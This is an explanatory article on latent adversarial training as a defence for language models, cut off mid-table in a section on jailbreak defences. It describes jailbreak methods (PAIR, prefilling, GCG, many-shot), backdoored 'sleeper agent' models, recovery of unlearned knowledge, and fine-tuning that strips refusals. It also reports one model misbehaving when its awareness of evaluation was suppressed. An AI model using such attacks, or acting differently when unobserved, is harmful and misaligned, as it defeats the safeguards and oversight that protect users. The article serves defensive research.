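# Latent adversarial training against jailbreaks, backdoors, recovery of unlearned knowledge and harmful fine-tuning

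## What latent adversarial training is, and the four threats it has been used against

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method of fine-tuning a neural network, in recent work usually a large language model, so that it keeps behaving well while an adversary disturbs its internal activations. The adversary is an optimisation procedure that searches, for each training example, for a small change to the activations that makes the model misbehave. Training then adjusts the model to give the right answer despite the change. The adversary is used only during training, so users get an ordinary model. Developers hope this model will resist attacks they did not anticipate.

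Researchers have used LAT against four threats: prompts that stop a model from refusing, behaviour planted through poisoned training data, recovery of knowledge that a developer tried to delete, and further training that removes a model's safeguards. The first papers to apply LAT to large language models date from 2024, and the method is still in use. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) proposes a new variant and explains that disturbing activations is practical because it avoids having to generate attack prompts, which is expensive and can never cover every attack.

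### Activations, weights and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B-chat, the Meta model used in much of the early LAT work, has 32. Each layer computes an update from the vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds that update to the vector. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Networks with this structure are called transformers.

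The numbers in the residual stream are the model's activations, and they change with every prompt. The weights, learned during training, determine what each layer computes and stay the same between prompts. Someone who can only type prompts can influence the activations only through the words they choose, while someone with a copy of the model can overwrite the activations directly or train the weights further.

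Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In refusal training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. Much fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, using a fraction of the computing resources. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used LoRA for its LAT run, and attackers also use LoRA.

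Researchers disagree about how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, draw on work by Samyak Jain and others, who likened fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of underlying capabilities. Capabilities that seemed to be gone have come back after a few steps of retraining or after part of the network was pruned, which supports this view. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, call the debate active and point to other work in which fine-tuning did alter capabilities and internal representations. The case for LAT depends a good deal on the answer, because a latent adversary would have few harmful capabilities to elicit if ordinary fine-tuning already removed them.

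### Why ordinary adversarial training covers mainly the attacks it was trained on

The older remedy is adversarial training, which *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes as generating examples that make the model fail, then training on them. It needs an example of a failure in order to fix it, and the fix may not extend far beyond the examples. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) points out that the text classifiers Ziegler's group trained this way remained somewhat vulnerable even to the attack method used in the training. Part of the paper's explanation is that networks memorise the attacks or rely on superficial features that the attacks happen to share. In most of the paper's image-classification runs, adversarial training also left the classifier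 weaker against unfamiliar kinds of attack than it had been before.

Attacks are harder to search for in text than in images. With an image, an attacker can calculate how the model's error changes with each pixel, then shift all the pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the error. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so a search for attack prompts has to try one substitution after another. Embedding-space adversarial training avoids this by perturbing the token embeddings, just before the first layer. LAT instead perturbs the activations deeper in the network.

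Searching over inputs also cannot find some failures. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses an example from Paul Christiano. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has publicly factored. An adversary would have to factor the number to write the triggering input, so adversarial training never finds the problem. If somebody publishes the factors after deployment, the model will misbehave when they appear in its input. The example is contrived, but the same problem arises wherever a condition is easy to check and hard to fake. Hubinger's more ordinary example is the date, which a model trained on web text may be able to use to infer whether training is over.

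### From worst-case guarantees to disturbed activations

Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it describe a situation instead of producing a concrete input. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input, and one example is "an input that contains the factors". Christiano set two conditions for any such scheme. It must remain easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model misbehaves, if one exists.

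Perturbing activations is one way to put this into practice. Casper and colleagues credit the idea to Christiano's 2019 post on worst-case guarantees, Hubinger's 2019 post on relaxed adversarial training, and Adam Jermyn's June 2022 post "Latent adversarial training". In the RSA case, an adversary with access to the activations can do without the factors by finding the internal state that the model would enter on recognising them, and imposing that state while the model processes a harmless prompt.

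This can fail in two ways. If the model encodes the state in a scattered or tangled form, no small change will switch it on, and the adversary will miss the problem. If the adversary can make changes of any size, it will always succeed. Near the last layer, it could simply push the activations towards the forbidden word, and the model would learn nothing useful from training against it. Designers therefore cap the size of the change, and this cap is called the perturbation budget. A budget that is too high breaks the first of Christiano's conditions, and one that is too low breaks the second. No theory gives the right value, and Casper and colleagues say they found it hard to choose one in a principled way.

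Computer vision researchers had used a similar method earlier for a different purpose. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017) perturbed the intermediate layers of image classifiers, mainly to make them more accurate on new, unaltered images. To save time, they reused the gradients from the previous batch of images as perturbations for the current one. In a small demonstration with a two-layer network on greyscale pictures, accuracy rose from 39.5% to 43.3%, compared with 40.5% for adversarial training on the input. The method also made the classifiers more robust to attack.

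In 2023, Shunsuke Kitada and Hitoshi Iyatomi applied latent perturbations to the attention mechanism of small language models. Casper and colleagues then perturbed the residual stream in models of up to seven billion parameters, and tested against backdoors and unfamiliar attacks. Their LAT was untargeted, meaning the adversary only pushes the model away from the desired output. A few months later, Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT, in which the adversary pushes the model towards a specified bad output, such as compliance with a harmful request. The developer therefore has to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, but not what triggers it.

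### An adversary stronger than a prompt writer

Casper and colleagues argue that a failure that is hard to find among prompts may be easier to find among activations. The space of possible prompts is immense, while the features that matter for a task occupy a much smaller part of the model's internal space, in a more compressed and abstract form. Work on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream, makes this plausible, since a single direction can switch refusal on or off in some chat models. Anthropic reported that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but misbehaved in 8% of cases in one trial where steering suppressed its recognition that it was being evaluated.

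The adversary can also produce latent states that no prompt can. Casper and colleagues note in a footnote that real inputs cannot produce every latent state, and they attribute LAT's potential to this, because it lets training cover failures for which developers have no example. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) has since proved that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt can produce a steered state. Intuitively, prompts are finite strings of tokens, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these points is very unlikely to give exactly another. The proof covers both random vectors and the kind practitioners use, which is the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Even a vector designed to match a prompt's state at one token position fails to match it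 at the next.

The theorem is about steering, and it covers only exact matches. A prompt could still come close enough to a steered state for the model to act in the same way, although Mishra and colleagues found no prompts that came close in experiments on three open models. Some of LAT's training therefore goes into resisting states that no user could bring about, and a successful attack on the activations does not show that any prompt would succeed. Resistance to the adversary does not guarantee resistance to prompts either. A jailbreak is a different text from the prompt used in training, and its activations may lie well outside the budget around that prompt, so whether the protection carries over has to be tested.

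Sheshadri and colleagues argue that adversarial fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted capabilities, and they hypothesise that LAT can better remove the circuitry behind them. A new prompt or a little retraining may bring back a suppressed capability, whereas a model that has lost the capability would have to relearn it from scratch. They judged that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis, and left the study of mechanisms to later work. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) makes a weaker claim as a reason for choosing LAT, that robustness enforced in the hidden layers can be more persistent.

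### The four threats, by what the attacker controls

A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. It may use persuasion, an assumed persona, a rare language, encoded text or a machine-generated string that makes no sense to a human reader. The attacker needs to control only the prompt, so anyone with access to a chat window can try. Some tests also let the attacker write the opening words of the model's reply.

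With a backdoor, or trojan, the attacker controls part of the training data. The poisoned examples teach the model a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, so the model passes any test that doesn't include the trigger. Almost anything can serve as a trigger, which makes defence difficult. In 2024 a team led by Hubinger built a "sleeper agent" that behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, much as his earlier post had imagined. The team found that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor.

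Relearning is an attack on models that have gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove specified knowledge, such as dangerous biology, while keeping the rest. The attacker tries to recover the removed knowledge with a small amount of further training. A few examples from the removed subject may be enough if unlearning only hid the knowledge instead of erasing it.

In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker can freely change the model's weights, usually to stop it from refusing requests in general rather than to recover a particular body of knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can attempt this, and Abbas and colleagues cite two studies in which very little data and computing power undid a model's safety training. Fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident.

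Relearning and harmful fine-tuning are both tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations rather than its prompt. Casper and colleagues used latent perturbations in training to produce a model that holds up when deployment differs from development in ways nobody foresaw. They made no claims about resistance to tampering. They wrote that the threat they had in mind was not an attacker with access to the latent space, and that resistance to latent perturbations was not their ultimate goal. Sheshadri and colleagues did test relearning, but their main experiments did not include fine-tuning that removes refusals. Later tests of LAT against tampering therefore measure a kind of robustness that the first paper on LAT in large language models did not aim for.

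### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the harmful output or, in some papers, the average grade a judge gives the attempts. The judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their judge's results by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful might be false positives.

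A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also measure how much the defence reduces the model's usefulness. They usually use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Many papers also measure how often the model complies with harmless requests, including some worded to resemble harmful ones.

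The standard test for unlearning is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Lower scores are better, down to the 25% expected from guessing. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B, the open model that Sheshadri and colleagues used, scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cyber, so its cyber score had much less room to fall.

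## Setting up a training run

A run of targeted LAT starts from a trained model and two datasets. One pairs each prompt with a good completion and a bad one. The other contains ordinary material, such as harmless conversations, to help the model keep its general abilities. For their jailbreak runs, Sheshadri and colleagues used other models to write the paired data. They gave Mistral-7B a few examples and had it generate harmful requests, then kept the medium-length ones and selected one from each cluster of similar requests. Zephyr-7B, a model fine-tuned to be helpful, wrote the compliant answers, and Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the refusals after being instructed to refuse. Untargeted LAT does not need the bad completions.

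### One iteration

Training repeats five steps, each time with a new batch of prompts.

1. Take a batch of prompts, each with its good completion (a refusal, say) and its bad one (a harmful answer).
2. Run the model on the prompts as far as the layers that the adversary will perturb.
3. Find the perturbation while the weights stay frozen. Add a small vector to the activations at each prompt token, and compute how far the model is from producing the bad completion. Calculate how that distance changes with each number in the perturbation, then move the perturbation one step in the direction that brings the bad completion closer. If the perturbation has outgrown the budget, shrink it back to the limit. Repeat, typically 8 or 16 times.
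4. Leave the perturbation in place and update the weights so that the good completion becomes more likely and the bad one less likely.
5. Take the perturbation away, run the model on the benign data, and include a loss that keeps its behaviour there intact.

The search in step 3 is projected gradient descent (PGD), and the "projection" is the shrinking back to the limit. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write out one step for the untargeted case, where the adversary raises the loss on the correct answer:

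$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon}\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\|\nabla_\delta L\|_2}\right)$$

Here δ is the perturbation, ε the budget, α the step size and Π the projection. Double bars denote the L2 norm, which is the ordinary length of a vector. They start from a random point and set α to a fifth of the budget. Five steps in a straight line would carry the adversary from the centre to the edge of the permitted region, so their eight steps leave some for moving along the edge. Other papers report only a learning rate for the inner loop. The distance the adversary travels can't be worked out from that alone, because it also depends on the size of the gradient or on how the optimiser rescales it.

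Sheshadri et al. perturb only the prompt's tokens when they train on paired completions. They optimize the perturbation to elicit a harmful answer and train the model to produce a refusal, so a perturbation fitted to the words of the harmful answer would have no matching position in the refusal. Perturbing the prompt still affects the completion, because later layers compute each token's update partly from the vectors of earlier tokens. He et al., who defend text classifiers against strings that an attacker appends to the input, perturb only the last 20 tokens.

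### The objectives

To write this as mathematics, split the model at the perturbed layer. The first part, f, turns a prompt x into activations, and the second part, g, turns activations into probabilities for the next tokens. The weights of both parts together are θ. A loss L is small when the model gives high probability to the completion y that it is compared with. Untargeted LAT, as Casper and colleagues define it, is then

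$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner maximisation is the adversary's search for a δ that raises the loss, and the outer minimisation is the training that lowers the same loss. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that δ is applied to the input, inside f.

In targeted LAT the adversary has its own goal, the bad completion ỹ:

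$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\, y_i\big)$$

For refusal training, Sheshadri and colleagues give each side a "toward" term and an "away" term. With c for the refusal, r for the harmful answer and P for the model's probabilities while the perturbation is present, the two losses are

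$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid x,\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1-P(c \mid x,\delta)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(c \mid x,\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1-P(r \mid x,\delta)\big)$$

In each line, minimising the first term makes one completion more likely, and minimising the second makes the other less likely. The defence loss is the attack loss with the two completions swapped.

The away term flattens out as the bad completion becomes unlikely. It is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, so training gains almost nothing by pushing the probability lower. If training instead maximised the loss on the bad completion, that loss would have no upper limit, and the model could keep increasing it while everything else got worse. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use LAT to stop a model from repeating private details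 that appear in its prompt. They also add a cut-off, dropping from the away term any token whose log-probability is already below −5, which is a probability of about 0.7%. They compute the toward term without the perturbation and apply the adversary only to the away term.

The full training loss adds a benign term, for which Sheshadri and colleagues tried two forms:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,P_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\;\|\;P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big]$$

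The supervised form (SFT, supervised fine-tuning) trains the model to reproduce the answers y in the benign data. The KL form penalises the model when its predictions differ from those of a frozen copy of the original model, whose weights are θ*. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Neither form involves a perturbation.

#### Preference and unlearning versions

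Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers and compares it with a frozen copy of itself. The loss falls as the trained model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the copy does. In the LAT version, the adversary minimises this loss with the labels swapped to find a perturbation that makes the model favour the harmful answer. The weight update then trains the model to favour the harmless answer while the perturbation is still in place. The frozen copy is never perturbed. The benign term is another DPO loss, on pairs of helpful and unhelpful answers.

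RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model's internal activations instead of its completions. At one layer, it moves the activations on text to be forgotten towards a fixed random vector and keeps the activations on other text close to those of a frozen copy of the model. The LAT version perturbs only the text to be forgotten. The adversary optimizes the perturbation to make the model predict that text accurately, and the weight update trains the model to bring the activations back to the random vector despite the perturbation. The adversary and the weight update therefore optimize different quantities, unlike in the refusal and DPO versions. Sheshadri and colleagues use the same adversary for unlearning by gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of the unwanted text.

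### A worked example

Suppose the perturbed layer holds only two numbers, h = (2, 0), and the rest of the model uses them to compute a refusal logit z = w·h, with weights w = (1, 1). The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the logit into a probability of refusing. The perturbation budget is 1.

With no perturbation the logit is 1×2 + 1×0 = 2, and the model refuses with probability σ(2) = 0.88.

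The adversary can add any vector δ of length up to 1, which changes the logit by w·δ. The most damaging choice points directly against w, so δ = −(1, 1)/√2 ≈ (−0.71, −0.71). The latent becomes (1.29, −0.71), the logit falls to 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59, and the worst-case refusal probability is σ(0.59) ≈ 0.64. Here we can read the best perturbation directly from w, but in a real network the most damaging direction changes from point to point, so PGD has to search for it iteratively.

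Training now takes one gradient step on w, with the perturbation left in place. For the loss −log σ(w·h), a step with learning rate 1 adds (1 − σ(w·h))h to w. The perturbed latent h is (1.29, −0.71) and 1 − σ(w·h) is 0.36, so the step adds (0.46, −0.25) and the new weights are (1.46, 0.75).

The adversary then searches again. The clean logit is now 2 × 1.46 = 2.92. The new w has length 1.64, so a perturbation of length 1 can subtract at most 1.64 from the logit. That leaves a logit of 1.28 and a worst-case refusal probability of 0.78. The old perturbation would have left the probability at 0.80. Each iteration needs a new search because the worst-case perturbation changes with the weights.

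An ordinary training step, computed on the clean latent, gives a useful comparison.

| | Weights w | Clean refusal probability | Worst case within budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| One ordinary step | (1.24, 1) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| One LAT step | (1.46, 0.75) | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The second weight has no effect on the clean prompt, whose second number is zero, but the adversary can exploit it. Ordinary training on the clean prompt therefore leaves it unchanged, while the LAT step shrinks it. Most of the gain here, though, comes from the LAT step being larger. The model was less likely to refuse under attack, so the same learning rate changed the weights more. Increasing the first weight to 1.46 and leaving the second unchanged would already bring the worst case to 0.76.

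A budget of 2 or more is too large in this example, because the adversary can then cancel the latent (2, 0) completely, and no choice of w keeps the worst-case refusal probability above 0.5. At best, training could then make the model's output independent of the latent, which would ruin the model for every other purpose.

### Choosing the adversary's layers, budget and steps

Casper and colleagues perturbed one layer in each run. After testing different layers, they chose a fairly early one in transformers, the third of 24 in their text classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own budget, and settled on four, spaced evenly through the network. Adding layers also strengthens the adversary, so a budget tuned for one layer may be too large for four. Four perturbations of length ε have a combined length of 2ε, and the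 early ones also change the activations in all later layers.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* compares which layers to perturb in a chat model, Qwen3-8B. When the adversary could perturb only one layer, attack success fell most with layers 8 to 16 and markedly less with the embedding layer or the final layers. The paper's explanation is that by the middle of the network the model has processed the text beyond its surface wording but has not yet settled on an output. Perturbing the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together reached a given attack success rate in fewer training steps than perturbing any single layer.

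By contrast, *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found that in BERT-base, a small language model used there as a classifier, perturbing the embeddings gave far higher accuracy than perturbing any later layer. That experiment used 1,000 customer queries to a bank to train the classifier to handle ordinary noise in text, which probably has its largest effect near the input. The Qwen3-8B comparison is the better guide for a chat model that faces deliberate attacks, and it favours perturbing either the middle layers or a spread of layers that includes them.

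Layer numbers don't carry over between models of different depth. Layer 24 is three-quarters of the way through a 32-layer Llama model, but just over halfway through the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. Duddu and He avoid the problem by placing their four layers at about 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9 of each model's depth.

There is no principled rule for choosing the perturbation budget, so developers search for one that works. Casper and colleagues trained with a range of budgets and plotted the trade-off between robustness and clean performance. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a sweep in every experiment, and Duddu and He tuned their settings with a grid search. A budget is too small if the model still behaves well under perturbation before adversarial training, and probably too large if the defence loss never falls during training.

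Both the layer and the kind of training affect where that upper limit lies. In their RMU runs, Sheshadri and colleagues got the most benefit from perturbing the layer just before the one that RMU redirects. One layer earlier, they had to use a smaller budget because the adversary otherwise kept the model from unlearning at all. An overly strong adversary can also make the model produce gibberish instead of harmful replies, and training against gibberish does little to improve a defence. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* uses a strength setting instead of a norm limit, and found that beyond a certain strength the perturbed model's replies kept getting more varied but became less harmful.

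*Efficient Safety Alignment* reports less difficulty in choosing the budget. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell steadily as the budget grew, with little further improvement beyond 1, and the settings chosen there worked unchanged on other model families. The paper concludes that the method is not sensitive to the exact value within the useful range. However, the sweep is evidence only about attack success, and a budget in the range where attack success has levelled off can still reduce the model's general ability.

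Budgets are also hard to compare between papers because activations differ in scale from one model to another. A budget of 2 may be a large disturbance in one model and a slight one in another. Anyone reproducing a run should check in the code whether the limit applies to each token position or to the whole prompt, since a limit per position lets the total disturbance grow with the prompt's length.

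More inner steps usually produce a stronger perturbation, but each one requires a forward and a backward pass. He and colleagues estimate that eight steps take about two-thirds of the computation in a LAT run. Sheshadri and colleagues calculate that their jailbreak defence, which perturbs the embeddings as well as the deeper layers, needs nine times as many passes as plain refusal training. Each of their LAT runs still finished within 12 hours on a single data-centre GPU.

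The option that takes the least compute is to add random noise instead of searching for a perturbation. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) does this for only 20 training steps, then averages the new weights with the original ones to limit the loss of ability. Random noise is a much weaker adversary because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is unlikely to line up with a harmful one. As a control, Casper and colleagues used random noise of the same size as the LAT perturbations, and LAT usually gave the better trade-off.

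### Plain or whitened distance

A plain L2 limit treats all directions in the activation space alike, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. Whitening rescales the space so that the variation is equal in every direction. The procedure limits the adversary's perturbation to a ball in the rescaled space, then converts the perturbation back. In the original space the ball becomes an ellipsoid, so the perturbation can be large along directions where activations normally vary a lot, but only small along those where they hardly vary.

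The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence that it helps. Casper and colleagues tried a simpler version that rescales each neuron separately and found no clear difference from the plain limit. They also clipped every perturbed activation to the range seen in the current batch, another way to keep the adversary in a relevant part of the space. Sheshadri and colleagues tried full whitening when training a model to unlearn the Harry Potter books. The model unlearned less but kept more of its general ability. They also switched to LoRA in that experiment, so the result can't be attributed to whitening alone. Later papers still use the plain limit by default.

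### Which weights to train, and on which benign data

Training all the weights gives the defence the most freedom but takes the most memory. LoRA is now the common choice for chat models. Duddu and He train adapters of rank 64, about 2.1% of the model's parameters, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses the same rank. He and colleagues update all the weights in their standard LAT runs, and found that training a much smaller module saved computation with some loss of robustness. Sheshadri and colleagues used both approaches for unlearning, with LoRA for gradient ascent and full updates to parts of three layers for RMU, as in earlier RMU work. None of these papers isolates the effect of LoRA on LAT, so the reason to use it is convenience.

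The benign data should resemble the tasks the model will be used for. Sheshadri and colleagues used UltraChat, a large collection of conversations, for refusal training. They used the "helpful" half of an Anthropic preference dataset for the backdoor runs, and encyclopaedia text together with Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, for unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on the UltraChat answers and used the KL form for Llama-3, and found that the KL form generally worked better. They suggest this is because a model that already writes better than the benign dataset gets worse by imitating it. The KL form uses the data only as text on which to preserve the model's own predictions. Duddu and He combine the two, giving the KL term half the weight of the other loss terms.

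The choice of benign data also affects how far one can trust a claim that the model kept its abilities. Duddu and He included 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, MMLU and a test of common sense, in their LAT training, then measured the loss of ability on 100 other questions from the same benchmarks. They report a drop of less than six percentage points. Since the model was trained on similar questions, this figure may understate the damage to abilities that the benign data didn't cover.

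### Published settings

The recipes in the table differ widely. The row for Sheshadri and colleagues describes their backdoor runs; for jailbreaks, they perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

| Source | Models and purpose | Layers perturbed | Budget and inner steps | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) | Five backdoored chat models | 4, 12, 20, 28 | Budget from a sweep | 1,024 steps on batches of 16 |
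| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) | Four chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters; jailbreaks | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6.0; 16 steps | LoRA, rank 64; 500 iterations with 4 updates each |
| Duddu and He (2026) | Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9B, OLMo-2-7B; leaks of private details | Four, at about 0.2, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9 of depth | 2.0; 8 steps | LoRA, rank 64; 60 iterations with 2 updates each |
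| He and colleagues (2026) | Classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Pythia-1.4B; appended attack strings | One: layer 4, 8 and 4 respectively | 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5 respectively; 8 steps | All weights |

The amount of training varies even more than the budget. Duddu and He make 120 weight updates in total, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* makes 2,000, against an adversary with three times the nominal budget. Two defences called LAT may therefore differ greatly in strength, and a poor result for one recipe doesn't mean the others will do poorly. Every model in the table has fewer than ten billion parameters, so anyone training a larger one has to search for suitable settings from scratch.

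### How runs go wrong

Some runs fail outright. Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as hard to configure and tune, and found that the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size affected the results. To keep training stable, they had to mix in ordinary fine-tuning and handle NaNs ("not a number"), the error values a computer produces when a calculation overflows or has no defined result. If a NaN reaches the loss, a single update can spread it through the weights and destroy the model. Training was also unstable when they combined LAT with R2D2, an adversarial training method that searches for attack strings in text, and they left that combination for future work.

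A run can also finish normally but damage the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* applied one LAT recipe to four chat models and measured three abilities before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. For the fluency score, a language model judges how well written the replies to harmful requests are, whether or not they refuse.

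| Model | IFEval | Fluency | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

The same settings did almost no harm to Qwen but severely damaged Llama, so each new model needs its own sweep. Gemma-2-9B lost less than two points on MMLU but more than two-thirds of its instruction-following score. Because MMLU only requires choosing among a few options, a model can still do well on it after it has stopped being useful in conversation. The LAT run was a comparison for another defence and followed the original procedure, apparently without tuning for each model, so a careful sweep might have avoided much of the damage. Measuring instruction-following and reading some replies at each checkpoint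 would reveal this kind of failure early.

The hardest failure to notice during training is a mismatch between the latent adversary and the real attack, because the training losses measure resistance only to the adversary used in training. The sweep therefore needs to include real text attacks as well. He and colleagues ran LAT on a password-checking task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, and the trained classifier got every clean example right. An attacker who appended ten optimised tokens still succeeded 88% of the time, against 92% with no defence. R2D2, which trained on attack strings of that kind, reduced the rate to 4%. He and colleagues suggest that latent training transfers poorly when the attack string is about as long as the prompt.

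## Training a model to refuse jailbreak prompts

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the main test of LAT against jailbreaks in 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They trained two Meta chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked them with text prompts.

They trained on the requests, refusals and harmful answers described above. The sample requests that Mistral-7B imitated came from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. On Llama-2, they compared four kinds of training:

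- refusal training alone, with no adversary;
- R2D2, which trains the model against attack strings found by searching through text;
- refusal training with an adversary that perturbs the token embeddings;
- refusal training with an adversary that perturbs the embeddings and also layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. This is the LAT model.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) had introduced the embedding-space method two months earlier. The LAT model extends that defence, so comparing the two kinds of training shows what the deeper perturbations contribute.

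### Six attacks and three measures of usefulness

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in six ways:

- **Direct request:** the harmful request with nothing added.
- **PAIR:** a second language model keeps rewriting the request, using the target's replies to improve it.
- **Prefilling:** the attacker writes the opening words of the reply, so that it starts out compliant.
- **AutoPrompt** and **GCG** (greedy coordinate gradient): two methods that use the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the request.
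- **Many-shot with GCG:** the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, along with a GCG string.

StrongReject, a grader based on GPT-4o, judged whether each attack had worked. Usefulness was measured with MMLU and a single-turn version of MT-Bench, in which a language model marks replies to open-ended questions. GPT-4 also wrote harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, to test how many the model would answer. This last measure is crude because it counts refusals by looking for stock phrases, so a useless reply without them passes.

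They trained each defence three times with different random seeds and reported the averages.

### R2D2 and the cost of searching for attack strings

R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defence) is ordinary adversarial training with GCG as the adversary. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to propose token substitutions, runs the model on 512 candidate strings and keeps the one that works best. R2D2 takes five such steps for every harmful request in a batch, then trains the model to refuse despite the string. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes per adversarial example, compared with 10 of each for their embedding-space adversary.

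The search protects the model well against the attack it uses. Xhonneux and colleagues tested a published R2D2 model based on Mistral-7B. GCG never succeeded against it, and neither did AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR succeeded on 60% of requests in their detailed results, but the main text gives 40%.

The same R2D2 model answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests, such as requests for a story or for help with baking a cake. Xhonneux and colleagues had worded these as commands, like the harmful requests in HarmBench, the dataset used for training. When they chatted with the model, it refused a plain command to tell a story but agreed when they asked politely. It also complied with a harmful request when they asked politely. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests based on their wording as much as their content.

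Standard benchmarks can miss this problem. MMLU is usually run without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the model's. A model might refuse questions only when the template is used. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions.

### Moving the adversary into the embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), introduced by Xhonneux and colleagues, keeps the basic form of R2D2's training but replaces the search for a string with a small change to every token's embedding. The adversary takes ten gradient steps towards a harmful answer. For Llama-2 and Mistral, it can move each embedding by at most 5% of the average embedding's length. The model then learns to give the same short apology to every harmful request. Seven-eighths of the training data is ordinary conversations, which preserve the model's usefulness.

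The other version, CAPO, trains without ordinary conversations. Its preference loss, related to DPO, rewards the model for favouring the apology over the harmful answer while the perturbation is in place. The loss also penalises the model for drifting far from a frozen copy of itself. Xhonneux and colleagues rely on this penalty to stop the model from refusing everything.

The experiment tested five small models on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The table gives results before and after training as percentages, except for MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10.

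| Model and method | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
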